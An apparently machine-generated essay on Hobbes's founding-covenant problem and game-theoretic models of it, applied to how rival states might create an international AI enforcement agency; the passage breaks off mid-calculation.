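# Hobbes's problem of instituting a sovereign, and how an AI enforcement body could be created

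## The objection: who enforces the agreement to create an enforcer?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that people should have a government and obey it, because without one they cannot rely on one another's promises and so live in constant danger. In his account, they escape by agreeing among themselves to set up an authority strong enough to make promises hold. Readers have long objected that if people in that condition cannot rely on agreements, it is hard to see how they could rely on the agreement that sets up the authority. The same difficulty arises whenever rivals with nobody above them want an enforcer, as states competing to build advanced AI now might. An international agency with power to enforce limits on all of them would have to be created by an agreement that nobody could enforce when it was signed.

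### Life without a common power

A state of nature is a condition in which no common power can enforce agreements among the parties. Hobbes begins from rough equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies, so nobody can rely on their own strength for safety. People then quarrel because they want things they cannot share, distrust one another (Hobbes's word is "diffidence"), and care about reputation. Distrust is the most troubling cause, since it affects even people who would happily leave others alone. Anyone who expects an attack has a reason to attack first, and their neighbour can work this out too. Hobbes calls this condition war, meaning a standing readiness to fight, which he compares to a spell of bad weather rather than a single shower. While it lasts, nobody has much reason to plant or build, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".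 He did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this at once. His examples, collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, are some peoples of America (as he imagined them), countries that have fallen into civil war, and sovereigns in their dealings with each other.

The obvious way out is a promise not to attack. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes calls any mutual transfer of rights a contract. A contract becomes a covenant when at least one party has to trust another to perform later. A lecturer at Pomona College gives the example of a student who pays tuition in August for a lecture in February. A promise not to attack someone at night is also a covenant, and a demanding one, because it has to be kept every night from then on.

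Hobbes thinks such promises fail without a power to back them. If neither side performs at once, the covenant is void "upon any reasonable suspicion", unless some common power can compel both. The first to perform has no assurance that the other will follow, and in a state of war has disarmed in front of an enemy. In the next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he adds that covenants become valid only when there is a civil power able to make people keep them. The most quoted version is in the second part of *Leviathan*: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He allows exceptions, such as a ransom promised to a captor, but people have most reason to fear a breach when the covenant is a general pact not to rob or attack.

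Modern readers often put this in terms of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. In the story that gives the game its name, two prisoners must each decide whether to talk to a prosecutor. If both keep quiet, each serves two years. If both talk, each serves five. If only one talks, the talker goes free and the other serves eight. Each prisoner does better by talking, whatever the other does (freedom beats two years, and five years beat eight), so both talk and serve five years when they could have served two. Replacing "talk" with "attack" and "keep quiet" with "wait" gives Hobbes's problem of distrust. A pact doesn't change the payoffs. Once the parties have made it, each must choose whether to keep it or break it, and as the lecturer at Pomona College points out,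 that choice has the same structure as the one they were trying to escape.

Scholars disagree about whether this is the right game. A note in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* lists John Rawls, Brian Barry and David Gauthier among those who see a prisoner's dilemma played once. Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton saw one played repeatedly, so that a player who cheats today could lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. Kavka, in a later manuscript, and Peter Vanderschraaf preferred an assurance game, in which joint cooperation is best for all but cooperating alone is worst. The choice matters because in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain the other will keep the peace still gains by attacking. In an assurance game, that player would rather keep the peace too, and the only obstacle is doubt about the other side. Good information might remove that doubt,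 but it would not remove the temptation to attack in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How a multitude founds a commonwealth

Because promises alone are not enough, Hobbes wants a sovereign, a person or assembly with recognised authority and enough force to make others keep their agreements. He rejects less demanding arrangements. A small alliance gives little security, because a few extra fighters on the other side can decide the outcome, which invites an attack. In a large crowd where everyone follows their own judgement, people hinder one another. An alliance for a single war falls apart after the victory, when the members no longer share an enemy or no longer agree on who the enemy is. The sovereign power therefore has to be permanent and decide with one will.

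He recognises two ways of getting there. In a commonwealth by acquisition, people submit to someone who already has power over them, as when a conqueror spares the defeated on condition that they obey. In a commonwealth by institution, the future subjects create the state by mutual agreement. Hobbes treats the results as equally legitimate. The objection is aimed at institution, so the procedure needs setting out with some care. Hobbes describes it once in chapter 17 and again, slightly differently, at the start of chapter 18. Together the two passages give three steps:

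1. Everyone covenants with everyone else to accept as their representative whichever person or assembly the majority chooses.
2. They choose.
3. Everyone, including those who voted for somebody else, authorises the winner, which means taking the winner's acts and judgements as their own.

Hobbes has each subject say "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself to this man", on condition that the listener does the same. *Hobbes's Social Contract* (2019), notes for a political philosophy course at Pomona College, separates two acts in that sentence. Giving up the right means losing the liberty to ignore the sovereign's commands. Authorising means letting the sovereign act in one's name, and this turns a crowd into a single body that can act.

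In Hobbes's account, the subjects covenant only with one another. Because the sovereign is not a party to the covenant, the sovereign cannot break it, and the subjects cannot cite a breach as a reason to leave. A person who dissents after the vote must either accept the majority's decision or stay in the condition of war, where anyone may destroy him without injustice.

Almost everything the subjects promise lies in the future. They promise to abide by a vote they have not yet held and to obey permanently commands nobody has yet given, and each relies on all the others to do the same. This is a covenant of mutual trust as chapter 14 defines it, made in the state of nature, the one condition where Hobbes says such covenants are void.

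### The argument and its two premises

Written out, the objection is short:

1. Nobody can rely on a covenant unless an enforcer stands behind it.
2. To found an enforcer, people who do not yet have one must rely on a covenant.
3. So people cannot found an enforcer by covenant, and those who start without one stay without one.

In *Hobbes's social contract* (1987), a chapter of her book *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*, the philosopher Jean Hampton asks how Hobbesian people can keep the contract that institutes the sovereign if they can keep virtually no contracts. Hampton wanted to rescue as much of Hobbes as she could, but she accepts that without an effective answer "his argument collapses". In her version of the objection, people fight because many are too short-sighted to see the long-run benefits of cooperation, and the rest are reasonably afraid of dealing with someone like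 that. But the objection holds under any explanation of why covenants fail in the state of nature, as long as that explanation also applies to the founding covenant.

A defender of Hobbes cannot simply soften the first premise and say that covenants hold often enough without a sword, because Hobbes needs that premise for his own case. He writes that if a great multitude could observe justice with no common power over them, then so could all mankind, and there would be no need for government at all. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book, Theodore Zenzinger calls the result "Hobbes's dilemma". People could institute an absolute sovereign only if they were already able to keep agreements without one, in which case they would not need it. The defender therefore has to show why the founding agreement is easier to keep than an ordinary promise not to steal, or find a way to a sovereign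 that does not go through such an agreement.

Hampton takes the first course and denies premise 1, at least as a claim about every agreement. She argues that people trying to escape prisoner's dilemmas need not face another one. They may instead face a coordination game, which has several stable outcomes and in which each player wants to match what the others do. Her chapter opens with David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised each other anything. Neither would gain by stopping while the other rows. If submitting to a sovereign is like this, the founding agreement needs no enforcer, and premise 1 can stay true of ordinary covenants. One could equally say that premise 2 fails, because an arrangement that requires so little trust is hardly a covenant. Which premise we reject matters less than whether submission resembles rowing, since a person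 who submits alone may end up at the mercy of everyone who did not.

The other main reply, conquest, rejects premise 2. A conqueror has an army before anyone promises anything. Hobbes still describes a bargain, in which the defeated obey in return for their lives, but the conqueror can already enforce it. Accepting this reply means leaving premise 1 unchallenged and giving up the idea that equals could create an enforcer by agreement, which was the original puzzle.

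### Compliance, selection, empowerment

Hampton points out that "surrendering the right to all things" is only a metaphor, and asks what people would concretely have to do. Asking this divides the objection into several difficulties, which may have different solutions.

The first difficulty is the compliance problem. Each party has to do its part in the founding agreement, such as handing in weapons or obeying the first unwelcome order, before anyone can punish it for refusing, and it is unclear why it would. This is the original form of the objection, and its severity depends on which game the parties are playing. The problem looks hopeless in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it can be solved if each party becomes confident enough that the others will do their part.

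Even if everyone is willing to obey an enforcer, they may disagree about which one. The selection problem is how parties with different preferences settle on one. Game theorists call the two-player version a battle of the sexes: both players want to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. *Prisoner's dilemma and coordination games* (2013), a seminar handout from Pomona College, contains a version for Hobbes's England, in which two people have to settle on Charles or Oliver as sovereign. One prefers Charles and the other Oliver, but the worst result for both is to back different men. Each would give way if sure that the other never would, so each has a reason to appear unwilling to yield. Hobbes's answer is a majority vote, but a vote settles the matter only if the losers abide by it, which brings back the compliance problem. His warning to dissenters has the same weakness,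 since it deters nobody unless the majority will act together against them.

Even a sovereign whom everyone accepts needs police, soldiers and money. The empowerment problem is how the chosen enforcer gets the people and means to enforce with, when each party would rather others supplied them. Hobbes writes as if the covenant solved this problem. He says the authority the sovereign receives gives him the use of so much strength that terror of it keeps everyone in line. But the subjects hand over a right, not the strength itself. Chapter 14 says the right to govern includes a right to levy money for soldiers, but the sovereign can't pay them until somebody hands over the money. The lecturer at Pomona College finds it "very strange" that Hobbes, who knew how little words accomplish without force, did so little to explain how the words of the contract produce actual force. He suspects that Hobbes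 could have filled the gap from his earlier chapter on power.

Zenzinger describes the incentive behind the gap. Everyone wants dangerous criminals caught, but few people want to catch them, and a person who stays at home is just as safe if enough others volunteer. This is usually called second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the punishment of cheats without helping to punish them. Second-order free riders, unlike ordinary ones, may obey every rule and still leave the sovereign without constables. Threatening those who refuse to serve doesn't easily solve the problem, because punishing them requires people who are already serving. Zenzinger applies the same argument to conquest. A conqueror needs a force to carry out his threats, and its members also need a reason to risk their lives.

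A model, an experiment or the founding of a real state therefore counts against the objection only to the extent that it solves one of these problems, and it may not solve the others. People can agree on a ruler and then fail to pay for one. They can also pay for an enforcer whom somebody else chose long ago, but their willingness to pay is then poor evidence that they could have chosen one themselves.

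### Firms under one government, states under none

How much force the objection has for AI depends heavily on who the rivals are. Two AI companies in the same country might each be willing to slow down if the other did. They may well distrust each other, but they are not in a state of nature, because a government with courts, police and tax revenue already stands above them and could turn their understanding into law. Hobbes holds that once such a power exists, fear of the other side's breach is no longer reasonable, and whoever promised to perform first has to do so. There are still serious questions about whether a particular government would act and whether it could tell what goes on inside a company's data centres, but the companies do not have to create an enforcer.

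That holds only while the government is stronger than the companies and has authority over both. If the companies are in different countries, each has its own enforcer but they share none, so a deal between them is about as secure as relations between their governments.

No such enforcer exists between governments. Hobbes uses sovereigns as his standing example of the state of nature, and describes them as gladiators with weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another. So the objection applies in full only between states. A joint AI agency, meaning an international body created by agreement among rivals to verify and enforce limits on AI development, would be the counterpart of a commonwealth by institution. It would face all three problems. Its members would have to hold back their own AI projects before it could punish anyone for cheating. They would have to agree on who runs it, though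 each would prefer an agency that favored its own side. And they would have to provide its inspectors, money and any means of coercion, while each hoped the others would provide most of these.

Hobbes says that hostility between sovereigns does not cause the misery that individuals suffer in the state of nature, because sovereigns protect the industry of their subjects. States therefore have less reason than individuals to leave their condition, and a government that feels tolerably safe behind its own defences might sensibly decline to put anyone above itself.

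Hobbes's assumption of rough equality may also fail among states. If the weakest can no longer threaten the strongest, the strongest has little need to bargain. One developer, state or coalition that has pulled ahead of the rest could then set and enforce the rules for AI, much as the victor does in a commonwealth by acquisition.

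## What Hobbes's own text allows

The objection starts from the premise that nobody can rely on a covenant without an enforcer. If Hobbes believed this of only some covenants, the founding covenant might be an exception. His writing on the point is less uniform than his famous line about covenants and the sword suggests.

### When a covenant is void

Read literally, Hobbes's rule that reasonable suspicion voids a covenant (chapter 14, paragraph 18) means that the covenant holds until someone has grounds for suspicion. Two paragraphs later, he adds that the fear must come from something new, such as a sign that the other side does not intend to perform, because a worry that didn't stop someone from promising should not excuse them from performing. People who covenant without an enforcer know that they have none, so they can't later use that as a reason to back out.

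It would help the founders of a commonwealth considerably if a covenant could be voided only by a fear based on some new fact, but Hobbes doesn't keep to this rule. In chapter 15 he says that covenants of mutual trust are invalid wherever either side fears a breach, and that nobody can remove the cause of this fear while the state of war lasts. Shortly afterwards he says that mutual promises without any security "are no covenants". Even requiring a new fact offers little protection in practice, since in the state of nature everyone judges whether their own fears are justified. Someone who sees a neighbour sharpening a knife can count that as a new fact, and there is no court to decide whether the knife is a threat.

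Hobbes considers other reasons people might keep their word and finds them weak. Some people take pride in keeping it, but too few to rely on. He says the most that two people with no government over them can do is make each other swear by the God they fear, but he thinks most people fear other people more than they fear God. So the first premise is close to his own view, with exceptions.

The most important exception is when the other party has already kept its side of the agreement. For instance, a freed prisoner who owes a ransom no longer has to worry that the captor will break the agreement. The only remaining question is whether the prisoner would do better by cheating.

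### The reply to the Foole

Hobbes raises this question through a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole reasons that since each of us is responsible for our own survival, we should make, keep or break covenants according to what benefits us. His strongest example is a breach that benefits someone so much that they need never fear anyone again, such as winning a kingdom by treachery.

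Before answering, Hobbes narrows the question. He sets aside promises where neither side has any security, and asks only about cases where one party has already performed or where some power can compel performance. His argument then runs as follows:

1. We should judge an action by what the person could foresee. A reckless act that happens to turn out well was still unwise.
2. In a state of war nobody can survive by their own strength, so everyone needs confederates who will defend them.
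3. Confederates would accept or keep a person who thinks it reasonable to deceive them only by mistake.
4. Nobody can reasonably stake their life on other people's mistakes, so it is against reason to break the covenant, even if the breach happens to pay.

Stephen Darwall points out in his lecture notes, *History of Modern Ethics*, that Hobbes does not deny that breaking a covenant can turn out to be profitable. On one natural interpretation, people should do whatever has the best expected result for them, and breaking a covenant never does. Darwall contrasts this with Gregory Kavka's interpretation, on which the stakes are so high and the evidence so poor that people do better to adopt a rule (keep covenants unless your life is in danger) than to calculate each time. If others can tell what sort of person they are dealing with, being reliable may be the only sure way to be thought reliable.

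Cheating probably does have the better expected result in some cases. In *Hobbes & Political Contractarianism*, a review of David Gauthier's collected essays, Andrew I. Cohen remarks that the Foole fully understands the benefits of deception and parasitism. Cohen suggests that conceding the argument to the Foole may do little harm, since a society can be stable without a proof that reason always favours honesty. That seems right about a society with working institutions, but founders do not have them yet.

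On Hobbes's own terms, the reply does not cover the founding covenant, because he excludes promises made when no one has yet performed and no power can compel them to. A defender could try to extend the reply to the covenant by having people disarm in turn. Suppose half of a village hands its weapons to the chosen sovereign first. The other half is now dealing with people who have performed, so by Hobbes's argument it has good reason to follow. If the first half can work this out in advance, it has good reason to begin. Hobbes's warning against performing first rules this out, because he thinks words are too weak to restrain "ambition, avarice, anger, and other passions". He seems to think that the second half would have good reason to disarm, but that the first half would still be foolish to bet their lives on it.

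The threatened punishment also depends on what everyone else does. A villager who alone holds out against a sovereign has no confederates and is in serious danger, but he has allies if half the village holds out with him. So the reply gives a person reason to comply only if they expect most others to comply. The Foole's example of winning a kingdom is also more tempting on the founding day than later. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect a rebellion to succeed, and that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel against him. The first claim is plausible when the sovereign has an army, but less so when his subjects have just disarmed and he has not yet recruited anyone.

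A defender of Hobbes can still use the passage, because Hobbes assumes there that people in the state of nature form groups for their defence and throw out members who cheat. The founders of a commonwealth may therefore have cooperated before, although Hobbes thinks such groups are too small or too short-lived to keep anyone safe for long.

### What people still have to do after the founding day

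Perhaps the founding covenant needs no trust because everyone completes it at once. In chapter 17 the subjects say, in the present tense, that they authorise this man and give up their right. The tense matters because Hobbes says in chapter 14 that "I will that this be yours tomorrow" transfers a right today, whereas "I will give it to you tomorrow" only promises to transfer one. If everyone authorises the sovereign at the same moment, the founding looks like a cash sale, in which neither side has to trust the other to pay later.

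Chapter 18 fits this idea badly. There the people covenant that they *shall* authorise whomever the majority chooses, and the losers still have to do so after the vote. Even the present-tense version leaves duties that people can default on. They can transfer a right in an instant, but for Hobbes that means taking on a duty not to obstruct whoever receives it, which continues long after the ceremony. He adds that anyone who transfers a right must also transfer the means of enjoying it, as far as they can. Someone who sells a mill, for example, may not divert the stream that drives it, though they could do so at any time after the sale.

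In chapter 21, Hobbes says that subjects may not use force to protect someone else from the sovereign's punishment. A timid man can send a substitute to an ordinary war, but everyone who can bear arms must serve when the defence of the commonwealth needs them all. Subjects keep the right to resist anyone who tries to kill or imprison them, including the sovereign's officers. Their obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. But a new sovereign cannot protect anybody until people serve and pay, so it is unclear why they must do so before they are protected. Simultaneous authorisation therefore settles who gives up their right first, but solves neither the compliance problem nor the empowerment problem.

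Gauthier thinks authorisation does more than this. In Cohen's account of the essays, it is the key to how subjects change their "normative space", the reasons and justifications that apply to them. They replace their private judgements with a public standard, which is right because it is final, not because it matches some independent truth. In a late essay Gauthier uses a similar idea against the Foole, arguing that a person who covenants creates a reason that should override self-interest. The Foole misses this reason because he sees only advantage. Cohen doubts that this shows the Foole has made an error, because someone who cannot see such reasons is more like a colour-blind person in a conversation about colour than someone who has miscalculated.

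Alex Worsnip uses a different argument to reach a related view in *Hobbes and normative egoism*. Some scholars think Hobbes grounds every reason in the agent's own good, either act by act or through rules that benefit the agent over time. S. A. Lloyd thinks he grounds morality in what we can justify to one another. Worsnip takes a middle position, on which people in the state of nature have only self-interested reasons. These reasons lead them to covenant, but the covenant then binds them even when keeping it is against their interest.

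If Gauthier or Worsnip is right, a founder who defaults acts wrongly, not just imprudently. But the other founders still don't know whether he will default. Gauthier says that such reasons need "motivational appeal", which presumably has to come from institutions, and he leaves the subject to political theory. Worsnip describes the obligation as holding for people who have covenanted and left the state of nature, and who can expect others to comply because a sovereign enforces compliance. Hobbes makes the obligation itself depend on trust, since in the state of nature a reasonable suspicion cancels the covenant. So people must already have some confidence in one another before they can be bound by the covenant that is supposed to provide it.

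### From two steps to one

Hobbes had earlier described the founding differently. In *De Cive* (1642), people who meet to set up a commonwealth are already a democracy, almost by the very fact of meeting, because they accept that the majority will decide. David Singh Grewal explains in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016) that this democracy can then keep its power, lose it through inactivity, or deliberately transfer it to a king or a small council. *The Elements of Law*, which Hobbes had circulated in manuscript in 1640, also makes democracy the first form of government.

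The two-step version makes the selection problem easier, because a sovereign already exists by the time anyone chooses a king, so the choice is an ordinary act of government. But the first step still requires an explanation of why people would turn up, and why they would go on accepting majority decisions when they lose and after they have gone home. Hobbes says that people see the need for a commonwealth when their minds are quiet. Grewal notes that Hobbes never explains why people with no institutions to protect them would reach this calm insight in a way coordinated enough for them to act together.

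In *Leviathan*, Hobbes merges the steps. The multitude still votes, but its vote directly creates the sovereign, and democracy becomes just one of the forms a commonwealth can take. J. Matthew Hoye links the change to the English Civil Wars in *On J. Matthew Hoye*, a reply to critics of his book. He argues that Hobbes removed the democratic stage to undermine the self-governing towns, where republican ideas had taken hold. This seemingly left Hobbes without an account of how new regimes begin.

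Hoye finds the missing account in chapter 12 of *Leviathan*, on religion, where Hobbes says that founders gain a following because people believe them to be wise, sincere, loving and favoured with divine revelation. In *Sovereignty as a Vocation in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Hoye (2024) also draws on chapter 20, which says that people who institute a sovereign do so because they fear one another, not the person they choose. Hoye takes this to mean that the crowd contains one person whom the others do not fear, and argues that this person is an exceptionally virtuous founder.

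Hoye acknowledges that this is a minority interpretation, and it relies heavily on a chapter about religion. One of his critics, Meghan Robison, objects that what matters to Hobbes is whether people *believe* in the founder's character. Hoye largely accepts this, but says the belief depends on how the founder behaves. Belief is enough to address the objection about founding, because a person whom everyone trusts is an obvious choice of sovereign, which would do much to solve the selection problem. Trust in the founder may also help with compliance, though each follower could admire the founder and still doubt that the neighbours will comply. This approach works only where such a person exists, and Hobbes gives no method for producing one.

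### Whether anyone has to leave the state of nature

A more drastic response is to accept the objection. On this interpretation, Hobbes's state of nature is so bad that no series of rational decisions leads out of it, and we should not imagine people leaving it even as a thought experiment. His aim is to show people who already have a government why they should obey it. Agreement still matters, because Hobbes holds that the defeated owe obedience only once they have submitted.

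Much in *Leviathan* supports this. Hobbes ends the book by remarking that there is scarcely a commonwealth in the world whose beginnings anyone could justify in good conscience. He criticises rulers who base their title on the justice of an ancient conquest when they could point to the power they hold. He also says that anyone who lives openly under a government's protection has tacitly submitted to it. Worsnip likewise treats the state of nature as a device for finding out what reasons people would have before making any commitments. Hoye reports that few scholars consider the covenant a historical event.

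Other passages are harder to reconcile with this reading. In chapter 13, Hobbes says that people can leave their natural condition, partly through their passions and partly through their reason. In chapter 17, he lists institution as one of the two ways sovereigns actually get their power. He may have believed that people could institute a sovereign but not shown how.

Hobbes's case for obedience doesn't depend on how a government began. If almost any government is better than civil war, people who have one should keep it. But this argument doesn't help people who have no common power and want to create one.

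### Why Hobbes proposes no sovereign over states

States are the clearest example of parties in that position, and Hobbes does not tell them to create a common power. He says in chapter 21 that commonwealths live in a condition of perpetual war. In *De Cive* he calls peace between them an intermission, during which each side judges its security by the other's strength and intentions rather than by their agreements. He says in chapter 30 that the law of nations is the same as the law of nature, and that the only court that applies it to sovereigns is their own conscience.

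Hobbes does allow states to form leagues. In chapter 22 he says that a league with nobody to enforce it is valid as long as no just cause of distrust arises. Leagues between commonwealths are therefore lawful, and "profitable for the time they last". This repeats the milder rule from chapter 14, and Hobbes seems content with it here. States can make useful agreements without an enforcer, provided they don't expect those agreements to survive serious suspicion.

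Grewal discusses two explanations of why Hobbes stops there. The first comes from the international relations theorist Hedley Bull, who argued that states are less vulnerable than individuals and so need a common power less. Grewal finds this compatible with his own explanation, the second, but incomplete. He argues that Hobbes expected a "well-ordered commonwealth" to change its citizens' passions, and that a state able to secure real peace at home would be unlikely to wage aggressive war abroad. In a world of such states, a global sovereign would be unnecessary. Grewal admits that Hobbes implies this theory more often than he states it, and that it needs some reconstruction.

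Hobbes's remarks on why states fight make the theory hard to accept as a complete explanation. In chapter 17 he says that cities and kingdoms expand on any pretence of danger and try to weaken their neighbours, and that they do so "justly", because they have no other way to be safe. They act from fear, which good order at home doesn't remove. Grewal himself traces the state of nature to uncertainty about who is a threat. A sovereign ends that uncertainty among his own subjects by judging for all of them, but nobody judges between two sovereigns. Two governments with peaceful, contented populations could still race to build advanced AI because neither was sure what the other would do with it. Grewal can answer that Hobbes was describing the badly ordered states of his time, but each state would then have to know that its rivals were well ordered, which it might also doubt.

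Bull's explanation has more direct support, in Hobbes's remark that sovereigns protect their subjects' industry. It also makes Hobbes's silence about a global sovereign depend on what weapons can do. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist in international relations, came to favour a world state because of the danger of nuclear war. Grewal regards this as a false Hobbesianism, but if Bull is right, Morgenthau fairly extends Hobbes's reasoning. On that reading, a government that cannot shield its subjects from a rival's weapons no longer gives them the safety that made a global sovereign unnecessary.

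## Models in which choosing a sovereign is a coordination game

People who want a common power and have none need a workable account of how to create it, whether or not Hobbes did. Jean Hampton's account still relies on agreement among equals, but in her view they need not face another prisoner's dilemma when they try to leave the state of nature. *The Social Contract in Leviathan and the Prisoner's Dilemma Supergame* treats the agreement to obey a sovereign as a prisoner's dilemma and examines whether repeating the game could make the agreement hold. If Hampton is right, creating an agency to stop the race to build advanced AI might not be a prisoner's dilemma, even if the race itself is.

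Eggers (2011) argues in *Hobbes and game theory revisited* that attacking a neighbour, keeping a covenant and founding a state may each be a different game, because game theory describes particular choices with particular outcomes. He complains that most commentators fail to distinguish them. He is also among those who think Hobbes did not need to solve the game of founding a state.

### Surrendering to a chosen sovereign

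Zenzinger prints Hampton's games using ranks, where 1 is a player's favourite outcome and 4 the least favourite. In every cell A's rank comes first. Daily life in the state of nature looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A does not | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A does better by not cooperating (1 beats 2, and 3 beats 4), and the same goes for B. Now suppose that A and B have settled on a sovereign, and each must decide whether to surrender to her:

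| | B surrenders | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A surrenders | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

A should surrender whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If B surrenders, A gets her first choice by surrendering and her last by holding out. If B holds out, A gets her second choice by surrendering and her third by holding out. Holding out alone is the worst outcome because the holdout faces the sovereign and the other person together. Zenzinger notes that even short-sighted people would surrender here, since the choice requires no thought about the future.

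Strictly speaking, this isn't a coordination game, because it has only one stable outcome and neither player has to guess what the other will do. The compliance problem has also disappeared, which should make us suspicious.

It vanishes because Hampton ranks surrendering alone above nobody surrendering. This is plausible with three people, since the sovereign and A are two against one. But in a crowd of a thousand, the sovereign and one supporter face 998 others. The supporter has given up the right to act on her own judgement, and perhaps her weapons, in return for protection that the sovereign cannot yet provide. The matrix assumes a sovereign already strong enough to protect a lone supporter. A sovereign by institution gets that strength from people's surrender, so she lacks it when the first person decides, whereas somebody who already had it would be closer to a conqueror.

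Hume's example of the rowing boat can include a similar assumption. In the matrix that Pomona College students received, every outcome except both men rowing is equally bad, so a man loses nothing by starting to row. Skyrms's address *The Stag Hunt* (2001) ranks rowing alone as the worst outcome, because the lone rower wastes his effort. The title comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. The stag hunt is another name for the assurance game. If submitting to a sovereign is like rowing in Skyrms's version, the founders need to trust one another.

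### How much trust joining requires

Give the outcomes numbers, with higher numbers now better. Each of two people must decide whether to join the commonwealth, and the table shows what one of them gets:

| | The other joins | The other holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 4 | 0 |
| Hold out | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other person joins. Joining is worth 4*p* on average, and holding out is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Joining is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is above 2/3. So someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will join should hold out, even though both would be better off if both joined. This threshold depends on the payoffs. In Skyrms's version of the hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared deer is worth 4, and hunting deer alone gets nothing, so the threshold is 3/4.

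Repetition doesn't remove the need for trust. Skyrms shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. He compares two strategies, always defecting and cooperating until the other player defects. Over the whole game, two cooperators can expect 7.5 each and two defectors 5 each. A defector who meets a cooperator can expect 7, from 4 in the first round and 2 in every later one, while the cooperator can expect 4. The best response is therefore to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. Cooperating is better only if the probability that the other player is a cooperator exceeds 2/3, which by coincidence is again the threshold. The Foole can still defend defecting by saying that he expects to meet other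 Fooles.

Suppose the payoff for holding out alone in the founding example rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the holdout can rob neighbours who have just disarmed. Holding out is now better whether the other person joins (5 rather than 4) or holds out (2 rather than 0). The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and trust no longer helps, because even someone certain that the other will join does better by holding out.

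If a lone holdout can expect to lose more than 1 in punishment, joining becomes the better reply to someone who joins. A fine of 5 with a one-in-four chance of getting caught is enough, since the expected loss is 1.25. But on the founding day, nobody exists yet to collect the fine. Michael Moehler does a similar calculation for an established state in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*. His Foole gets 3 by obeying, 6 by cheating undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches him, so obeying is better once the chance of detection exceeds 3/8. A newly appointed sovereign could not detect cheating that often, though a working police force might.

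Barry's (2010) reading of Hobbes in *David Hume as a Social Theorist* seems to avoid this difficulty only for an established commonwealth. He argues that the sword's purpose is to provide a background assurance that makes covenants valid, including the covenant to obey the sovereign, rather than to compel obedience. In an established commonwealth, each subject obeys partly because they can expect the others to. But the sovereign can give that assurance only after enough people have begun to obey.

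Gregory Kavka, whose *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* appeared in the same year as Hampton's book, also treats founding as a coordination game, though his has two stages. He adds that subjects have a "double tie of obligation". Each owes obedience to the other citizens under their contract, and also directly to the sovereign, as someone who has made a gift must carry out its terms. In the example, such obligations could replace the missing penalty. A person who hates breaking promises enough to lower the value of holding out by more than 1 would join a willing partner without any threat of punishment. Hobbes thinks too few people are like that. Moehler comments that Kavka's argument for founding is some distance from Hobbes's text, and Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, says that both Kavka and Hampton stray too far from it, though Kavka called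 his theory "Hobbesian" rather than Hobbes's.

The compliance problem therefore remains, but its form depends on whether a founder does better by joining or by holding out when everyone else joins. If joining is better, the founders only need enough confidence that the others will join. If holding out is better, they need an enforcer or unusually strong consciences, even if the founding is called a coordination game.

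Even the easier form does not explain where the confidence would come from. Skyrms thinks that a state of nature and a commonwealth must both be stable, since otherwise people would have no trouble leaving the first or could not stay in the second. To move from one to the other, everyone would have to change their mind about what the others will do, and he admits that ordinary game theory cannot explain why they would.

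He therefore turns to models in which people adapt over time. If nearly everyone plays safe, the few who try to cooperate do worse than the rest, and the population drifts back to playing safe. Random mistakes can eventually push the group into cooperation, but they can also push it out again, and when mistakes are rare the group spends almost all its time playing safe. Cooperation collapses even faster in a model where the players are arranged in a circle and interact only with their neighbours.

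Skyrms gets better results in two cases. In the first, everyone deals with one central person, who changes strategy much less often than they do. If this person starts cooperating, the others will probably follow within two rounds, and over the long run the group cooperates about half the time. The same person can end the group's cooperation just as quickly. In the second, people learn whom to deal with. If they do this faster than they change strategy, cooperators find one another and prosper, and the rest slowly copy them. Skyrms says that this can explain "a modest social contract". This process fits a commonwealth that begins with a few willing members and grows, but it fits less well with Hobbes's covenant of everyone with everyone.

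### Choosing between candidates

Hampton's second game concerns who the sovereign will be. Each person would most like to rule. Failing that, each would rather have the other as sovereign than have none. In ranks, where 1 is again best:

| | B backs A | B backs B |
|---|---|---|
| A backs A | 1, 2 | 3, 3 |
| A backs B | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

This game is the battle of the sexes. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes*, says that the name has fallen out of use "for obvious reasons" and calls the game the mixed-motive coordination game. Unlike the surrender game, it does have two stable outcomes.

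To see how much the disagreement can cost, return to the two Englishmen choosing between Charles and Oliver. Suppose that each gets 3 if they settle on his own candidate, 2 if they settle on the other's, and 0 if they back different men. The first player prefers Charles:

| | Second backs Charles | Second backs Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| First backs Charles | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First backs Oliver | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

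Suppose also that they have no custom or signal for deciding who should yield. Because their positions are alike, we can look for an equilibrium in which each insists on his own man with the same probability, *q*. A player will mix only if insisting and yielding are worth the same to him. Insisting gets 3 if the other yields, so it is worth 3(1 − *q*). Yielding gets 2 if the other insists, so it is worth 2*q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.6.

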